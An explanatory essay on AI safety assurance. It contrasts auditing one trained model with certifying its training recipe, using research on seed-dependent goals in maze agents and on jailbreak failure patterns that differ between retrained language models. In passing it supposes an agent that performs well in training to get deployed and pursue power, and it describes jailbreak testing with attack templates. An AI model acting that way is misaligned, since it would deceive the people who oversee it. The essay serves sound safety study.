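# Auditing a trained model or certifying its training recipe: safety assurance when learned goals vary by seed

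## What is the difference between auditing a model and certifying a training recipe?

Safety assurance for an AI system means giving other people good reason to believe that the system will not do serious harm. For systems that learn, one form of assurance is a goal audit, which investigates one trained model to find out which goals it has. Another is recipe certification, a justified claim about all, or nearly all, of the models that a training procedure would produce. This distinction hardly matters for ordinary software, because compiling the same source code twice gives the same program. But training a neural network twice can give two models that behave alike in every test the developer ran and differently in other situations.

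*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to find its way through computer-generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line. The agent is a neural network that receives an image of the maze and outputs a move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that moves which led to reward become more likely. The agent received a reward only when it reached the line. Even if the designers wanted an agent that seeks lines, it may have learned to seek yellow things, because every line it had to reach in training was yellow.

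The training recipe is everything the developer specifies before training. In the maze case, it consists of the maze generator, the network design, the reward, and the learning algorithm with its settings, or hyperparameters, such as the length of training. A training run is one full execution of the recipe. The seed, which is not part of the recipe, is a number that fixes the controlled randomness of a run. In the maze case, it can determine the network's starting weights and which mazes it trains on. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment of a run, and the released model is one checkpoint. A retrained copy comes from running the recipe again from the start, while an updated version comes from training an existing checkpoint further, say on larger mazes.

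Language models have the same structure, with a long first stage on general text (pretraining) and later stages that shape behaviour and refusals (post-training). In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They also saved 28 intermediate checkpoints in each of five runs, which makes one recipe, 25 runs and 165 checkpoints. They did this because most published findings about BERT came from a handful of checkpoints. Such findings apply to the checkpoints tested, but it is often unclear whether they also hold for the training procedure.

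### Why a reward does not fix a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. An agent rewarded for reaching yellow lines therefore need not want to reach yellow lines, or want reward. If a robot gets reward for picking up trash, training reinforces its routines for recognising trash, approaching it and putting it away. In the maze, training reinforces whatever detector brought the agent to the line, and a detector for yellow does that as well as a detector for lines.

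*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of maze precisely. In its terms, each maze is a level, the goal the designer intends is the true goal, and the goal that resembles it in training is the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing moves) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never gives a signal against perfect pursuit of the proxy. If the true goal is "line" and the proxy is "yellow", a maze whose only object is a yellow line is non-distinguishing, and the agent was trained only on such mazes.

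Adding a few levels that separate the two goals may not be enough. Suppose rewards are scaled so that an agent's total on any level lies between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels separates the goals, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within δ of the best possible. An agent that always heads for yellow loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than δ, that agent meets the stopping criterion. For example, if one maze in a thousand separates the goals and δ is 0.001, training could end with an agent that has either goal.

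The theorem shows that the wrong agent can slip through, but not how often it will. In practice, a little variety in training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues had another agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of a video-game level, where the coin always lay. It pursued the coin far more reliably when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. A developer who knows which confusion to look for can often train it away, but confusions that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with.

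The list of candidate goals is longer for more capable systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, also an Alignment Forum essay, considers a coding agent whose reward combines passed test cases with a score from another model. Several kinds of motivation would earn the maximum reward. The agent might care about reward itself or something close to it. It might want long-term power for some further end, and do well in training so that it is deployed. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower habits that together fit the reward. The argument concerns an idealised training process and is not based on measurements, but the logic is the same as in the yellow line example. When several motivations earn the same reward, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns.

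Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues call the goal that the reward expresses the intended objective, and the goal that the agent appears to optimize its behavioral objective. When they offered their maze agent a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, and it got there competently. By contrast, when Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, turned another agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck, which they count as an ordinary failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. They also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, so that inability cannot explain why it pursued a different goal.

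Shah and colleagues treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as pursuing that goal well. In this sense, an agent's learned goal is what it competently pursues, as an investigator infers it from behaviour or from the network's internals. This definition doesn't assume that the network contains a representation of a goal, or a desire.

Underspecification is the more general condition. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on new data of the kind used in training. If the pipeline selects only for that performance, which of those models it returns is arbitrary in every other respect.

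Underspecification and goal misgeneralization can occur separately. An image classifier can be underspecified without having anything that could be called a goal, and a recipe can produce goal misgeneralization in every run if every resulting agent seeks yellow. According to Shah and colleagues, when two sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the outcome depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, and on random effects such as the starting weights. The inductive biases are part of the recipe and stay the same in every run, while the random effects vary with the seed. The choice between auditing and certifying depends largely on how much each contributes to a learned goal, which is an empirical question.

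### Three claims

Let G be the unwanted goal, here "go to yellow". Running a training recipe R with a randomly chosen seed produces a random model M, so the recipe defines a probability distribution over trained models. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) uses the same idea in different notation, treating the weights from separately seeded runs as independent draws from one distribution. Three different safety claims are then possible.

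- Model claim: this particular model, m, does not have G.
- Recipe claim: a model M drawn from R has G with probability at most ε.
- Update claim: if m does not have G, then m still does not have G after further training of a stated kind, U.

The model claim contains no probability because the weights of m are fixed, and m either has the goal or lacks it. An auditor may be unsure which, but that uncertainty comes from the limits of the audit.

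The recipe claim is that the recipe's base rate, meaning the share of its possible models that have G, is no higher than ε. Sellam and colleagues summarise a recipe by averaging a score over seeds. If a model scores 1 when it has G and 0 otherwise, that average is the base rate.

Some properties belong only to the distribution of models that a recipe produces. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted 100 simple models to different random subsamples of one dataset on criminal reoffending. All 100 models gave the same prediction for one person in the data, but they split so evenly on another that the prediction was in effect random. Examining a single model would not have revealed this split, because each model gives a definite answer. Cooper and colleagues use the probability that two models from the same process agree about a case as their measure,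 which is by definition a property of the distribution.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example of a recipe claim. It proposes training a system to estimate how probable statements are, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The paper proves that this training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry more than a set level of risk if deployed behind a safety filter. The proof covers models that nobody has trained yet, which no audit could do. It rests on assumptions about how training moves through the space of possible predictors and how rare the dangerous ones are. One stage of the recipe, converting raw text into labelled statements, exists so far only as a list of requirements.

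The update claim is conditional, so it can be true of some kind of further training even if nobody knows whether m is clean, but it must specify that kind of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An update's effect on a model's goals thus depends partly on earlier training. A certificate for R does not cover R followed by U, which is a different, longer recipe.

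### Why neither the model claim nor the recipe claim implies the other

Suppose that an audit never errs, and that under recipe A for the maze agent, 60 per cent of seeds give a yellow-seeker and 40 per cent give the line-seeker that the designers want. The developer runs A once, audits the result, finds a line-seeker and releases it. The model claim is true, but the recipe claim is false for any ε below 0.6. If the developer loses the weights and runs A again with a new seed, the replacement has a 60 per cent chance of being a yellow-seeker.

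Only 1 per cent of seeds give a yellow-seeker under recipe B, so the recipe claim holds with ε = 0.01. The developer runs B once and releases the result without an audit. If the seed was in that 1 per cent, the deployed model is a yellow-seeker, and the model claim is false even though the recipe claim is still true.

A developer trains one model and copies it to every user, so recipe B carries a 1 per cent chance that every copy has the unwanted goal. This differs from a 1 per cent defect rate in a factory, where about one unit in a hundred fails and the rest work. If a hundred developers each ran B once, with independent seeds, the chance that at least one of them got a yellow-seeker would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

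The released model may also not be a random draw. Suppose the developer runs B a hundred times and releases the agent that solves mazes fastest, and suppose colour is quicker to detect than shape. If the batch contains a yellow-seeker, the developer will tend to release it. The 1 per cent figure is still correct for the recipe as written, but badly wrong for the recipe plus the selection step. To apply to the released model, a claim about the recipe has to cover the selection step too.

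Evidence for one claim can support the other. If the base rate is low, a given model is more likely to be clean, and clean audits of several separately seeded models suggest that the base rate is low. A single clean audit is weak evidence of this, because models trained with recipe A pass 40 per cent of the time.

### If every run gave the same goal

The difference between auditing a model and certifying its recipe would not matter if every seed produced the same goal, even with different weights. The base rate would then be either 0 or 1, and one correct audit would settle both the model claim and the recipe claim, including for every retrained copy. The verdict could still be bad. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical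 ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Identically trained models would probably share a defect like that, so a developer who found it in one would not need to check the others.

Researchers disagree about whether real training is like this. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, calls a training process highly path-dependent if different runs can produce very different models, and low in path dependence if all runs reach essentially the same simple solution. Its main example of convergence is grokking, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task learns little of use for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. The speaker leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possibilities quite plausible. Langosco and colleagues also reported that their agents' behaviour was consistent across seeds. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek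 (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found in a simplified version of the same maze that changing the seed alone could change which object an agent preferred.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists variation in a model's goal across seeds as an open question, and one reader replied that the answer probably differs between training processes. The reader also pointed out that convergence is hard to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Two runs that disagree refute convergence, but agreement is much weaker evidence for it, because there is about a 60 per cent chance that fifty runs of recipe B would all produce line-seekers.

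## Can one training recipe produce agents with different goals?

One training recipe can produce agents with different goals, at least when the agents are small. Langosco and colleagues reported consistency across seeds, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek found variation. These results are compatible because whether the seeds agree depends on which test the agents face.

### The coin, the corner and the gem

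Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on about 100,000 computer-generated levels and then moved the object it was supposed to reach. The agent in the coin game mostly ran past the moved coin. An agent that ignores coins will still touch some by chance, so they also measured how often the agent touched an invisible coin. The agent missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so it had learned a little about coins.

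Placing the coin randomly in a few training levels largely fixed this, and more randomness helped further. A similar remedy worked less well in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese had always been in the top right corner, and the mouse learned to go there. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

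In the maze with the yellow line, the trained agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The software shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, in their sample of levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view.

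### A hundred agents from one recipe

To remove this flaw, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, always 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. They redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, and touching either one ended the episode. A training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which made a hundred runs practical. Only the seed changed between runs, and they tested each trained agent on the same 1,000 unfamiliar mazes.

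They measured capability and preference separately, because reaching a gem by chance does not show that an agent seeks gems. Capability was the average number of steps the agent took to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent touched a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20 per cent of the time in a trial where the second object was invisible, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference.

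Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested a hundred agents trained with different seeds. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and a few capable ones had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went for the line and others still went for the gem, mostly without any loss of skill. For example, the agents from seeds 3016 and 3472 were both fully capable, but the first preferred the green line and the second preferred the yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues had reported the preference for the gem as consistent across seeds, but they had used only a red line, which most agents treat the same way.

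### Why the agents split

The proposed explanation is that the agent's choice of color channel is arbitrary and depends on the seed. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so the agent can find it through either channel or both and earn the same reward.

A green line on a black background is invisible in the red channel. An agent that relies on the red channel therefore sees only the gem and goes to it. An agent that relies on the green channel sees the line and the gem as equally bright, and the line has the shape it saw in training. The first agent seems to care about colour and the second about shape, but they may differ only in which channel they use.

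In the first experiment, a red line did not split the agents as a green line did, although it should have if this explanation were complete, with the roles of the channels reversed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the patterned maze backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels, so they trained another hundred agents on plain black backgrounds. The red-line and green-line results then looked much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they divided roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference, as expected of agents that use both channels.

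A regression tested the idea agent by agent. An agent that prefers green lines to red ones presumably relies on the green channel, so it should also pass over a red line for the yellow gem. The first preference explained 56 per cent of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, as if it had learned something about shape and also favoured green.

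Another result does not fit the channel-choice explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a hundred agents to reach a red line on black. The line is visible in only one channel, so they expected the agents to share a preference. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain. Channel choice probably accounts for much of the difference between seeds, but something else must vary with the seed too.

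### Behaviours that turned up once

To look for rarer outcomes, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair, and looked for agents whose results differed from the rest.

Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour, which is a failure of capability. An agent from the earlier batch, trained only on red lines, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green.

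With 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, some odd results will appear by chance. One agent seemed to rank three colours in a circle, but its preferences were all between 45 and 50 per cent, and the paper attributes the result to noise. Agent 439 is harder to dismiss, because its preference was strong over 1,000 mazes. This may still have a simple explanation, since a yellow line on black is invisible in the blue channel and an agent that relied on that channel alone would behave this way. A developer who trained ten agents would very probably not have seen one like it, and one case in 512 runs gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are.

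### What a tester of one agent would have got wrong

Suppose a tester receives only the agent from seed 3472, watches it choose the yellow gem over the green line a few hundred times, and reports that the recipe produces agents that follow colour. A second tester, with only the agent from seed 3016, reports that the recipe produces agents that follow shape. Both describe their own agent's choices correctly but are wrong about the recipe, which can produce either kind of agent.

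The second tester may also be wrong about the agent. Most of the hundred agents took the gem when the line was red, so an agent that chooses a green line over a gem may stop choosing lines when their colour changes. More trials with the same two objects would not reveal this. The tester needs to test more kinds of object to correct this mistake, and more seeds to correct the one about the recipe.

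### Earlier results with classifiers

Researchers had known for some years that the seed can determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They had mostly studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and have no goals in any useful sense.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the results of fine-tuning the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models performed almost identically on ordinary test sentences. But when tested on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", some models got nearly all of them wrong and others got most of them right. All 100 started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the variation came entirely from fine-tuning, the last and shortest stage of training.

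The difference seems systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that one group of these models used the grammar of the sentence, while the other did something close to comparing the two sentences as unordered bags of words. Later work found that the two groups also occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, which are like valleys in a terrain where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the training error.

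D'Amour and colleagues showed that the problem was widespread. They retrained image classifiers, medical models and language models with different seeds and checked that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary data. They then gave the copies stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe one property. For language, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on each task. One stress test measured how closely a model's judgements about sentences such as "a doctor is walking" tracked the actual share of women in each profession.

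| Recipe and number of runs | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference between sentences, 100 runs (McCoy and colleagues) | 83.6 to 84.8% correct | 0.0 to 66.2% correct when subject and object trade places |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, 50 runs (D'Amour and colleagues) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% correct on pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
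| BERT, similarity of sentences, 100 runs (D'Amour and colleagues) | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender shares in jobs of 0.3 to 0.7 |
| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to, 100 runs (D'Amour and colleagues) | 96.0 to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender shares in jobs of 0.26 to 0.51 |

Releasing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have solved the problem, because that score was only weakly related to how much a model relied on gender. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the later one, and copies that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other. The 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues pretrained from scratch also varied, with correlations from about 0.2 to 0.7 on a similar test of gender and occupation.

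Medical models varied too. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test images. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

### Newer studies

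Research from 2025 and 2026 has added many observations of seed effects, but most concern what a model can do or how it does it, and few concern its goals.

Capabilities can vary by seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance on some tasks falls into two clusters across seeds, so that a model of a given size either has the skill or lacks it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirmed that such skills appear suddenly and at random during training, using language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Larger models are more likely to acquire them. Reinforcement learning can be just as uneven. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained 20 agents to reach assigned squares on a small grid, and their success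 rates ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. None of these results is evidence about goals, because an agent can fail to reach its square without having acquired another goal.

Robot policies trained with different seeds can pursue the same goal by different methods. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds produced a policy that turned a peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but needed timing too precise for real hardware, so the researchers trained several policies with different seeds and kept the one that coped best with random disturbances to its movements. Their evidence of reliability therefore applies to that policy rather than to the training recipe.

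*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer to the maze result, although its models are again classifiers. They were trained on sequences of brackets that fit two rules equally well. One rule requires every bracket to be properly nested, and the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On sequences such as ")(", which satisfy only the second rule, some models apply the first rule and others apply the second.

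Changing the seed can also affect behaviour more than changing the reward does. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. On the study's measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the sign depended on the seed. These runs span 0.18, while the averages for the two rewards differ by only about 0.06. With only one run per reward, either could have looked better. Three seeds per reward are still too few to describe the spread.

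In the largest recent study of learned goals, Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents for their main analysis of preferences, but used one seed for each sequence of training goals. Their results therefore cannot show how much an agent's preferences would change if the same sequence were run again with a different seed, although they note that the many similar sequences partly make up for this. The 2023 maze experiments remain the most direct evidence that the seed alone can change a learned goal.

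### Is a colour preference a goal?

A sceptic could reply that a network which steers towards bright pixels in the green channel has a reflex, and that calling it a goal makes a toy result sound alarming. This objection has some merit, because if the channel explanation is right, an agent that takes the gem and leaves the green line may be unable to see the line. It would then differ from the other agents more in what it can perceive than in what it prefers.

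Under the behavioural definition used so far, though, a goal is whatever an agent competently pursues, so these agents have goals. They find their chosen object in about four steps in mazes they have never seen, which a fixed sequence of moves could not do. Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction exact. They calculated the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a device following a fixed rule about what is directly in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for a mostly random path. But they generated these paths by rule on a small grid, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

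Behaviour can also distinguish between possible descriptions of a goal. The coin agent might have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "run right". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so two parts of the same trained system had learned different proxies for the coin.

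Brown and Young provide the best evidence that such preferences are consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict choices between held-out pairs. The predictions matched the more frequent choice 89.73 per cent of the time, although training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen side by side. Shape mattered more than colour in their mazes, whereas the yellow gem result had suggested the reverse, so neither result establishes a general rule about what networks prefer.

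The maze agents therefore have goals only in a limited sense, and the seed can change those goals. The experiments do not show that seeds produce agents with different long-term plans, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may be too simple for the agents to learn anything general. But whether the agents differ in what they perceive or in what they seek, a tester faces much the same practical difficulty, because two systems can pass the same tests and then competently go to different places.

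### Would richer training remove the variation?

The agents may have learned different goals only because their training had so little variety. If the lines had come in every colour and there had also been unrewarded yellow gems, no agent could have earned full reward by chasing yellow. The coin experiment supports this, since a small amount of variety helped a great deal.

How much variety is enough depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents in two of their three environments kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10 per cent, and in the third until about 1 per cent. Agents did better when trained with methods that keep returning to levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The strongest version worked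 at every share above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a calculation of the best possible score that is rarely available outside toy problems. When the share was zero, it worked only if the method could edit other levels to create ones that separated the goal from the proxy.

These experiments don't show whether variety makes agents trained from different seeds learn the same goal, because the published curves give only averages over seeds, with standard errors. An average halfway between success and failure could mean that every agent was unreliable, or that half the agents had learned one goal and half the other.

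Each kind of variety in training also removes only the ambiguity it addresses. Moving the coin around teaches an agent that position is irrelevant but leaves open whether it is looking for something round or something gold. Large amounts of data have not removed such ambiguity in classifiers either. D'Amour and colleagues took a large image model pretrained on a much bigger set of images and repeated only its final training stage 30 times. Across the runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

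A developer could instead train for agreement directly. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that makes independently trained agents behave more alike while still performing well. But agents that behave alike could still all go for the gem.

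## Do safety findings on one language model hold for a retrained copy?

A safety finding about one language model holds only partly for a retrained copy, and how much of it holds depends on the kind of finding. If a model complies with 840 of 3,000 harmful requests, its failure rate is 28 per cent, and its failure pattern is the set of requests it complied with. Another model could have the same rate but a rather different pattern. In the most direct experiment so far, the pattern changed noticeably between pretraining runs that used the same recipe. The rate seemed to depend more on the recipe, though the evidence for that is weaker.

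Earlier work gave some reason to expect retrained copies to be interchangeable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. But those models had no safety training, so the study could not test whether refusals are stable too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They knew of no earlier study that had repeated a whole pretraining run, given both models the same safety training and checked whether they failed on the same prompts.

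### 150 related models

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. It includes three pretraining runs on each of 25 bodies of text, and those three runs differ only in the seed. The texts differ in their sources and in how the developers filtered and mixed them. Each model has one billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

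Chang and colleagues then put all 75 pretrained models through the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models. Each run trained the model first on example conversations, including about 110,000 meant to teach safe behaviour, and then on pairs of answers in which one was marked as preferred.

Some pairs of these models share a pretraining run and differ only in the post-training seed. Other pairs share a recipe but come from different pretraining runs, so they are retrained copies of each other. The remaining pairs differ in their pretraining text as well.

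The test used 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks, each a harmful request worded to get past a model's refusals. A language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so the researchers collected 20 answers from every model to every prompt. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals, and its 3,212 rates together describe its failure pattern.

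### Correcting the comparison for noise

To compare two models, Chang and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between their lists of rates. It equals 1 when the rates rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores the overall level, so it would still be 1 if one model complied exactly ten percentage points more often than the other on every prompt. The pattern across prompts can therefore be studied separately from the overall rate.

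Twenty answers per prompt give only a rough estimate of the compliance rate. A model that complies with a prompt half the time might do so in 8 of 20 answers, or in 12, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this noise with psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 method. They split each model's answers into odd- and even-numbered halves and correlated the two lists of rates. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 answers is ρ = 2h / (1 + h), which is higher than h because the full set has twice as many answers as either half. For models a and b with a measured correlation r, the corrected correlation is r / √(ρₐρ_b).

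For example, twelve of the models were pretrained on the same text and had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.953. Pairs that shared a pretraining run had an average measured correlation of 0.930. Dividing by a typical reliability of 0.945 gives 0.984, so most of their apparent disagreement was noise. Pairs from different runs had a measured correlation of 0.767, which becomes 0.81 after the same division, so most of their disagreement was real.

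### How much a new run changes the pattern

Averaged over the 25 recipes, the corrected correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 for models with different pretraining text. The order was the same in every recipe. Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The least similar pair from the same run had a correlation of 0.966, higher than the 0.857 for the most similar pair of retrained copies.

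A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. To remove this common element, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was overall and how hard each request was to refuse overall, and subtracted both. The retrained copies correlated at only 0.421 on the remainder, which is the effect of particular combinations of request and template.

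| Measure (Chang and colleagues) | Same pretraining run | Same recipe, new run | Different pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation, all jailbreak prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Corrected correlation after subtracting template and request effects | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| A prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
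| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another is reversed on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Retrained copies seldom disagreed completely. One copy complied at least nine times in ten and the other at most one time in ten on only about 0.2 per cent of prompts. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, a retrained copy complied about 7 per cent less often than the original. A list of jailbreaks known to work on the original is therefore a good place to start testing a retrained copy, but it can miss prompts on which only the copy fails.

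The classifier could have exaggerated the difference between runs. Models from the same run write very similar answers, so if the classifier mislabels one model's answer, it will probably mislabel the other's in the same way and make the two models look more alike. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. The same-run correlation exceeded the different-run correlation by 0.156 using their labels (95 per cent interval 0.036 to 0.294), and by 0.203 using the classifier's labels for the same answers. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the check covered only four models.

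Chang and colleagues also traced part of the difference between runs to a single number measured for each prompt. They subtracted the network's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusing, then measured how far each prompt's activity lies along that direction. When they set this number, prompt by prompt, to its value in another run's model, the failure pattern moved about half of the way (49 per cent) towards that model's. Giving the values to the wrong prompts moved the patterns apart. Much of the difference between runs seems to lie in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, at least in the one recipe they tested.

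### Running the same seed again

A developer who loses a model may not be able to recover it by rerunning the recipe with the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice, starting from identical weights and using the same text in the same order, and then applied the usual post-training. Across the original and the two reruns, models from different runs correlated at 0.844. On this recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

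Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different weights, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects rounding. In short test runs with one seed, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. These differences grew, and by the end of a full rerun with the same seed, the weights were 94 per cent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The reruns' prediction error on unfamiliar text and average benchmark scores were well within the normal spread for that recipe, so these ordinary tests did not reveal the change.

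The seed sets both the starting weights and the text order, and two further runs separated their effects. One combined the starting weights of one original run with the text order of another, and the second did the reverse. Sharing just one of the two did not raise the correlation between runs, which was 0.822 for pairs that shared only starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only text order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

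A finding about which prompts break a model therefore applies to a particular training run, which the seed number does not reliably identify. Anyone who wants to keep an audited model has to save its weights, because rerunning the recipe with the same seed produces a model that differs almost as much as one trained with a new seed. This evidence comes from repeating one run of one recipe, and developers who force their hardware to calculate in a fixed order might get closer to the original. Post-training was far more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated it from the same pretrained models with the same seeds, the corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999, even though they divided the work among processors differently.

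### What decides how often a model fails

The pretraining text made little difference to which jailbreak prompts broke a model, but it was the largest single influence on how often prompts succeeded. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rates over all the jailbreak prompts and split the variation among the 150 averages by source. The pretraining text accounted for 49 per cent, the pretraining run for 32 per cent, and the post-training seed for 19 per cent.

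Both the text and the run likely affect the failure rate, but it is uncertain which affects it more. The 95 per cent interval for the text's share runs from 12 to 70 per cent, and the interval for the run's share runs from 16 to 59 per cent. When a second classifier judged the answers, the shares were 23, 49 and 28 per cent, which puts the run first.

Other work supports an effect of pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining included positive writing about AI remained better aligned than baseline models after identical post-training. The timing of the data can matter too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that the last portion of pretraining text influenced how much of its refusal behavior a model lost in later training.

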